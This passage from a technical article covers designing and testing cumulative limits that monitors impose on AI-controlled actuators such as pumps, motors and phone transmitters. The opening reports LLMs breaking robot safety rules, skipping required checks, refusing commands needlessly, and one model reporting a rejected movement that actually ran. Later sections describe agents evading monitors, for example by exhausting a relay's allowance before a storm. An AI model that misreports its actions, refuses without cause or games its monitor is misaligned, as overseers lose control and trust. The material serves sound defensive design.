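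Over five sessions with the full conversation history, Gemini 2.5 Flash never broke the rules, Claude Haiku 4.5 broke them four times, GPT-4o-mini 19 times and the open model qwen3:8b 156 times. All four are small models that newer ones have since overtaken. Repeating the test in a physics simulation gave a similar ranking.

The models' behavior also changed as the sessions went on. They were supposed to check the camera, the distance to the nearest person and the battery before every movement. Once the battery was low, Claude skipped the first two checks for up to 15 commands in a row, and Gemini for up to 12. This did no harm, because the low battery already made refusing to move correct. GPT-4o-mini wrongly kept refusing commands for up to eight turns after the camera had come back. It once reported rejecting a movement that the robot carried out at the requested speed, so a total based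 on its reports would have missed that movement.

Long conversations are expensive, so developers often trim them. Bajrami and colleagues kept only the latest 20 messages and a short summary of the rest. This reduced lapses such as skipped checks and needless refusals by 42% to 57% in the three commercial models, but GPT-4o-mini's violations rose from an average of 3.8 per session to 7.2. Trimming would be a particular problem for a cumulative limit if the model had to remember how many litres it had pumped, because any pumping run older than 20 messages would count only if the summary included it.

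## How should a limit be matched to the hazard and tested?

A monitor can enforce its window correctly and still let a tank overflow if water stays in the tank longer than the window. Suppose the pump's limit is again 100 litres in any 60 minutes, but the tank now empties through an outlet whose flow falls with the water level. The volume decays exponentially with a time constant of 240 minutes, so about 78% of a burst is still in the tank an hour later.

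An agent that pumps 100 litres every hour adds each burst to what remains of the earlier ones. The level after each burst climbs towards

$$100\,(1 + e^{-0.25} + e^{-0.5} + \dots) = \frac{100}{1 - e^{-0.25}} \approx 452 \text{ litres}.$$

The level is about 286 litres after the fourth burst and 430 after the twelfth, and the monitor never records a violation. For any window W and time constant τ, the peak is $L/(1 - e^{-W/\tau})$. No schedule within the limit can exceed this peak, because at most L litres arrived during the last W, at most L arrived during the W before that and have drained for at least W, at most L arrived during the W before that and have drained for at least 2W, and so on.

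Smoothing the flow doesn't help much. A steady 100 litres an hour would still fill the tank to 400 litres.

### Matching the rule to the recovery

Suppose the tank overflows at 200 litres. Several rules would prevent an overflow, but some restrict legitimate pumping far more than others. The table treats each burst as instantaneous.

| Rule | Largest burst (litres) | Sustained rate (litres an hour) | Highest level (litres) |
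|---|---|---|---|
| 100 litres in any hour | 100 | 100 | 452 |
| 44 litres in any hour | 44 | 44 | 199 |
| 190 litres in any 12 hours | 190 | 16 | 200 |
| 100 litres in any hour and 130 in any 4 hours | 100 | 32 | 195 |
| Exponential total, ceiling 200, time constant 240 minutes | 200 | 50 | 200 |

The 12-hour window is three time constants long, so only 5% of a charge remains in the tank when the window expires. This window allows a large burst but a very low average. Keeping the hourly window and cutting the limit allows a smaller burst but a higher average, and the pair of windows falls in between. The exponential total does best on both burst and average because it rises and falls with the water in the tank.

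Its advantage depends on the time constant. If the monitor assumes τ but the tank drains with a longer time constant T, an agent that holds the total at its ceiling θ can raise the true level to θT/τ. A partly blocked outlet that doubles the time constant would let the water reach 400 litres while the monitor's total still read 200. If the tank drains faster than assumed, the limit is only stricter than necessary. The designer should therefore use the slowest plausible recovery, such as that of a dirty outlet or a motor whose fan has stopped.

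One machine can also have several hazards that subside at different rates. The pump's windings may cool in a few hours and the tank may take most of a day to empty, but wear on the shaft seal is permanent. Each hazard needs its own total, and the monitor should allow a command only if it would keep every total within its limit.

Guidance on starting motors already combines limits in this way. *Keep on Running* (Payne, Miguel and colleagues, 2022) cites a petroleum-industry standard with three starting requirements for large motors: two starts in a row, three in a row if the motor then rests for 20 minutes, and three evenly spaced over an hour. According to Ernst and Farison's *Motor Thermal Capacity Used*, many motors may start twice an hour from cold but only once when hot. Counting starts doesn't show whether a motor is hot or cold, so many relays also estimate the heat.

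### How a motor relay estimates heat

The model that Payne and colleagues describe treats the motor as a store of heat that current fills and the surrounding air empties. If U is the temperature above the surroundings, then

$$C\,\frac{dU}{dt} = I^2 r - \frac{U}{R},$$

where I is the current, r the electrical resistance, C the heat needed to warm the motor by one degree, and R the resistance to heat escaping. The time constant is RC. The relay expresses U as a percentage of the temperature at which it must stop the motor, and trips at 100%. It keeps separate estimates for the stator (the fixed windings) and the rotor (the part that turns). During a start, the rotor heats so quickly that the model ignores any heat escaping from it.

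When the motor stops, the heating term drops to zero and the estimate decays. The decay is usually slower at standstill because the motor's fan has stopped too. Some relays use the faster rate while the motor coasts to a halt, then switch to the slower one.

As in ABB's relay, the estimate must leave room for the next start. One of the paper's examples is a 300-horsepower pump whose hot rotor can withstand 21.3 seconds of starting current if it fails to turn. A normal start takes 6.5 seconds, so it uses 6.5/21.3, or about 30.5%, of the rotor's capacity. The relay therefore blocks a restart until the rotor estimate falls below 69.5%.

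The data sheet gave no cooling time, so the engineers worked it out from temperature sensors in the windings. The time constant at standstill was about 302 minutes, five times the 60 minutes they used for the running motor. In their other example, a 500-horsepower air compressor, it was 291 minutes at standstill and 50 minutes when running.

Without sensors or data, an engineer might have used Payne and colleagues' fallback for such cases and assumed that the motor cools as quickly at standstill as when running. Suppose the pump's rotor jams and the relay trips at 100%. With the measured time constant, the relay blocks a restart for about 110 minutes. With the fallback, it would allow one after 22 minutes, when the rotor was still at about 93%. Another start would take the rotor to nearly 124%.

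An agent could make this much worse by starting and stopping the pump whenever the relay allowed it. The relay's estimate would move between 69.5% and 100%, while the rotor's peak, calculated with the formula for the tank, would climb towards about 440%, and the motor would fail long before reaching that level.

A model that overestimates heat can shut down equipment unnecessarily. Ernst and Farison describe a 3,250-horsepower compressor whose relay allowed only about 7 seconds of starting current, when the curve that matched the motor allowed about 55. A normal start took 6 seconds, so the relay counted it as using 81% of the motor's thermal capacity instead of roughly 11%. The relay sometimes tripped the motor during a start and then blocked the next attempt.

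A temperature sensor can correct the estimate during steady running, but it responds too slowly to protect the windings in a sudden overload. The model also simplifies how a motor cools. Relays use one or two time constants, which Payne and colleagues judge sufficient for protection, although they cite research that needed at least three to describe the cooling.

### Damage that never heals

A motor cools down after running too hot, but the heat permanently shortens the life of its insulation. A limit on permanent damage therefore needs a total that never decays. Suppose a motor can make 10,000 starts before it needs an overhaul. An agent that stayed within the default limit of three starts an hour described earlier could still make 72 starts a day and reach 10,000 in 139 days.

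When an actuator reaches its lifetime limit, an authorised person should inspect or replace the worn part and then grant a new allowance, most safely by raising the ceiling and leaving the count alone. A technician who overhauls a motor at 10,000 starts would send a signed instruction setting the ceiling to 20,000. An agent that recorded this instruction and sent it again would gain nothing, because the ceiling would already be 20,000. An instruction to clear the count would grant another 10,000 starts each time the agent resent it.

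The monitor should also warn operators well before the ceiling, for example at 9,000 starts, so they can plan the overhaul. Otherwise the limit has the same drawback as a latch that nobody is available to clear.

### How laboratories test a phone's limit

A mobile phone's transmitter has a cumulative limit, and regulators have a detailed procedure for testing it. Radio waves warm the body, so the rules cap the specific absorption rate (SAR), the power that each kilogram of tissue absorbs, averaged over time. Phones used to comply by capping their peak power. In April 2019 the chipmaker Qualcomm launched Smart Transmit, which, according to Qualcomm's *Modernizing RF exposure management*, averages exposure in real time instead. The phone can then transmit strongly for a short period and reduce its power afterwards to keep the average within the limit.

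United States rules average the public's radio-frequency exposure over 30 minutes, but the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses much shorter windows when it approves devices. *RF Exposure Guidance Updates in New KDB Draft Publication 447498* (Tarditi, Harrington and Novicky, 2023) lists maximum windows of 100 seconds for frequencies below 3 gigahertz, 60 seconds from 3 to 6 gigahertz, and 2 seconds from 42 to 95 gigahertz. With the same average limit, a 30-minute window would allow 18 times as much energy in one burst as a 100-second window. The shortest windows apply to waves that deposit their energy in a thin layer near the skin, which heats up quickly.

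When a phone with Smart Transmit has used up most of its allowance, it drops to a reserve power instead of stopping transmission. Suppose its full power is twice the level it could sustain indefinitely, and its reserve is half that level. In a 100-second window, it can transmit at full power for about 33 seconds and at the reserve for the other 67, because 2 × 33 + 0.5 × 67 is about 100.

CTTL's *PART 2 Test Under Dynamic Transmission Condition* (2023), an accredited laboratory's report on a OnePlus phone, describes tests in which equipment that imitates a mobile network signals the phone to transmit at a higher power than it could sustain.

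| Test | What the laboratory does | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Varying power | Requests full power for 80 seconds and then half power; a second sequence varies repeatedly | The phone counts changes in power correctly |
| Dropped call | Requests full power for about 60 seconds, drops the call for about 10, reconnects and requests full power again | The record of past exposure survives a new call |
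| Change of band or technology | Switches after about 60 seconds at full power | Past exposure still counts when the permitted power changes |
| Change of antenna or device state | Makes the same kind of switch between antennas, or between states such as use at the head and at the body | The new configuration does not start with a fresh allowance |
| Change of window | Moves from a 100-second band to a 60-second band and back, and then the reverse | Exposure stays within the limit across both changes |
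| Two radios | Runs one radio, then both, then only the other | The phone adds their exposures together |

The phone passes if its time-averaged exposure never exceeds the limit of 1.6 watts per kilogram, averaged over one gram of tissue. The laboratory measures the phone's output with its own equipment, converts the readings to specific absorption rate (SAR) and calculates the running average, so the result doesn't depend on the phone's own records. The laboratory also measures SAR directly in the varying-power test.

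CTTL drops the call and switches bands while the phone is holding its power down to stay within the limit. A phone that lost its history would then return to full power and fail the test. If the call dropped after a long quiet period, the phone would have little history to lose, so a faulty phone could pass.

The procedure still checks only selected cases. It requires only one dropped-call test, on the grounds that the averaging works the same way in every band and technology. A programming error that affects only another band could go unnoticed. The test sequences are also standard, whereas an agent controlling a pump would search for the one that best evades its monitor.

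### What Canada and the United States require

Canada approves the averaging algorithm and the finished product separately. Manufacturers may use only algorithms on a list published by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED). Every product must also go through all the test cases in the standard RSS-102.SAR.MEAS, no matter when ISED approved its algorithm. A sound algorithm can fail in a particular phone if the manufacturer enters the wrong settings.

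ISED published the standard's second issue on 15 August 2025 (*Publication of RSS-102.SAR.SIM and RSS-102.SAR.MEAS*, 2025). The new issue adds time-averaging requirements for cellular, Wi-Fi, satellite and Bluetooth radios, according to *Canada*, a summary by CAICT, the Chinese institute that CTTL belongs to. CAICT expected the usual six-month transition, which would have ended in February 2026. SPEAG, which makes test equipment, reports in *Updates from the TCB Council Workshop of April 14* (2026) that ISED planned to add procedures for motion sensors soon.

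The FCC's requirements grew out of interim guidance. *RF Exposure Procedures* (Novicky, 2018) distinguishes two designs. If a phone limits the fraction of time it transmits, the manufacturer must demonstrate that the control algorithm can never exceed the permitted fraction. If the phone adjusts its power instead, it must pass specific test sequences. Novicky's 2019 presentation of the same title asks for tests at startup, in steady operation, and when a call drops and reconnects, with a moving average for every case. The FCC proposals that SPEAG reported in April 2026 concern measurement distances, oddly shaped devices and test equipment, not the averaging windows.

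### A test list for actuator monitors

A tester can check the pump's limit the same way, by attaching an independent flow meter and recording the water delivered each second. The monitor passes if no 60-minute stretch of that record contains more than 100 litres, regardless of the monitor's own total.

| Test | Procedure | Fault it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides of a boundary | Pump 100 litres just before the hour and request more just after; repeat at every internal block boundary | The monitor forgets charges too early |
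| Reset during a burst | Cut the power after 60 litres of a 100-litre run, restore it and request another 60 | The monitor loses the run or never saved it |
| Clock steps | Use up the allowance, then move the clock forward an hour, back an hour and to the correct time, requesting water after each step | Someone can create room by changing the time |
| Tiny commands | Run the pump for 0.4 seconds every half second for an hour | The monitor rounds small charges down to zero |
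| Mode changes | Use up the allowance in automatic mode, then request water in every other mode, including any with a different window | Each mode keeps its own total |
| Long repetition | Pump as much as the monitor allows for at least three time constants, with a spare tank for the overflow | The limit doesn't match the hazard |
| An ordinary day | Replay the commands of normal work | The monitor blocks legitimate use |

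As in the phone tests, each disruption should come when the allowance is nearly or completely used up. The long repetition takes 12 hours for the slow tank, and the tester has to measure the water level as well as the flow. Of the safety tests in the table, the original hourly limit would fail only the long repetition, with about 430 litres in the tank.

A monitor that blocked every command would pass all the safety tests, so the test of an ordinary day's commands is needed to check that the monitor isn't too strict. The tester should also run the list on a monitor with a known fault, such as a plain fixed window, because the tests are too weak if that monitor passes.

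### Checking every possible sequence

Tests cover only the command sequences that someone thought to try. If the monitor is small enough, a program called a model checker can cover every possible sequence. The engineer describes the monitor as a set of states and adds an observer that keeps an exact record of the last W. The checker then searches every reachable state for one in which the observer's total exceeds L.

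A reduced version of the pump illustrates the method. Time advances in ten-minute steps, the pump may deliver 50 litres in each step, and the limit is two such deliveries in any hour. With 20-minute blocks, the block design described earlier needs four counters, which can hold 15 combinations of values that add up to two or less. There are also 64 possible histories of the last six steps and two positions within a block, so the checker has at most 15 × 64 × 2 = 1,920 states to examine. This takes a computer a fraction of a second.

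If the programmer kept only three counters by mistake, the checker would find a sequence that breaks the limit, such as runs at 10:10, 10:20 and 11:00. At 11:00, the faulty monitor discards the block from 10:00 to 10:20, so it allows the third run, and 150 litres enter the tank in 51 minutes.

The full-size monitor has too many states to list, since its seven counters alone can hold about 89 billion combinations. The observer can avoid storing a whole hour of history by starting its count at any moment the checker chooses and stopping after 60 minutes, which takes only one total and one timer. If the limit holds for every possible starting moment, it holds for every 60-minute interval.

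A proof then has to show that, at every step, the observer's total is no larger than the sum of the counters for the blocks since the observer started. An accepted command adds the same amount to the total and the sum. A block boundary discards only the oldest counter, and an hour contains too few boundaries for that counter to belong to a block the observer has covered. The monitor keeps the sum of its counters at or below L, so the observer's total can't exceed L either. An automated solver can check these cases for all values of L and W at once.

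The BlockHammer paper uses a related method for its memory defence, but its analysis appears to leave a gap when a refresh falls partway through an epoch, as explained earlier. A proof covers only the events in its model, so an engineer should include power cuts, restarts, clock errors and mode changes among the steps the checker can take. The proof also can't show whether 100 litres in 60 minutes was the right limit for the tank.

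### When the limit stops the machine at the wrong time

A strict limit can itself be used to cause harm. Suppose the 300-horsepower pump drains a basement and its motor is cold. Shortly before a storm, an agent starts and stops it three times in quick succession. The relay allows all three starts because together they use 91.5% of the rotor's capacity, which is within the limit. It then correctly responds to the heat by blocking a fourth start for about 83 minutes, while the basement floods.

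A reserve prevents this. If the monitor lets the agent start the motor only when the rotor estimate is below 39%, the agent gets two starts from cold, which take the estimate to 61%. An operator, who is subject to the ordinary threshold of 69.5%, can still make a third start. The agent's and the operator's starts have to count towards the same estimate, or the reserve would add heat that the motor can't withstand. Smart Transmit's reserve power similarly keeps some transmission available to a phone after a burst.

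Long waits can also tempt people to bypass a limit that is working properly. Payne and colleagues describe a 2,000-kilowatt motor that tripped after an overload and needed about 53 minutes to cool. Its operators were used to waiting eight minutes after a normal stop, so they questioned the settings, which turned out to be right. The paper recommends calculating these waits before the motor enters service. A monitor could also display the time remaining.

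How strict a limit should be depends on which mistake would do more harm. Needlessly stopping the pump that fills the tank delays some work, but failing to stop it when necessary floods a room. For the drainage pump, a damaged motor may be a smaller loss than a flooded building, so its operators need a way to override the relay and start the pump. The override should still add the heat from that start to the estimate, so that the next decision accounts for how hot the motor is.
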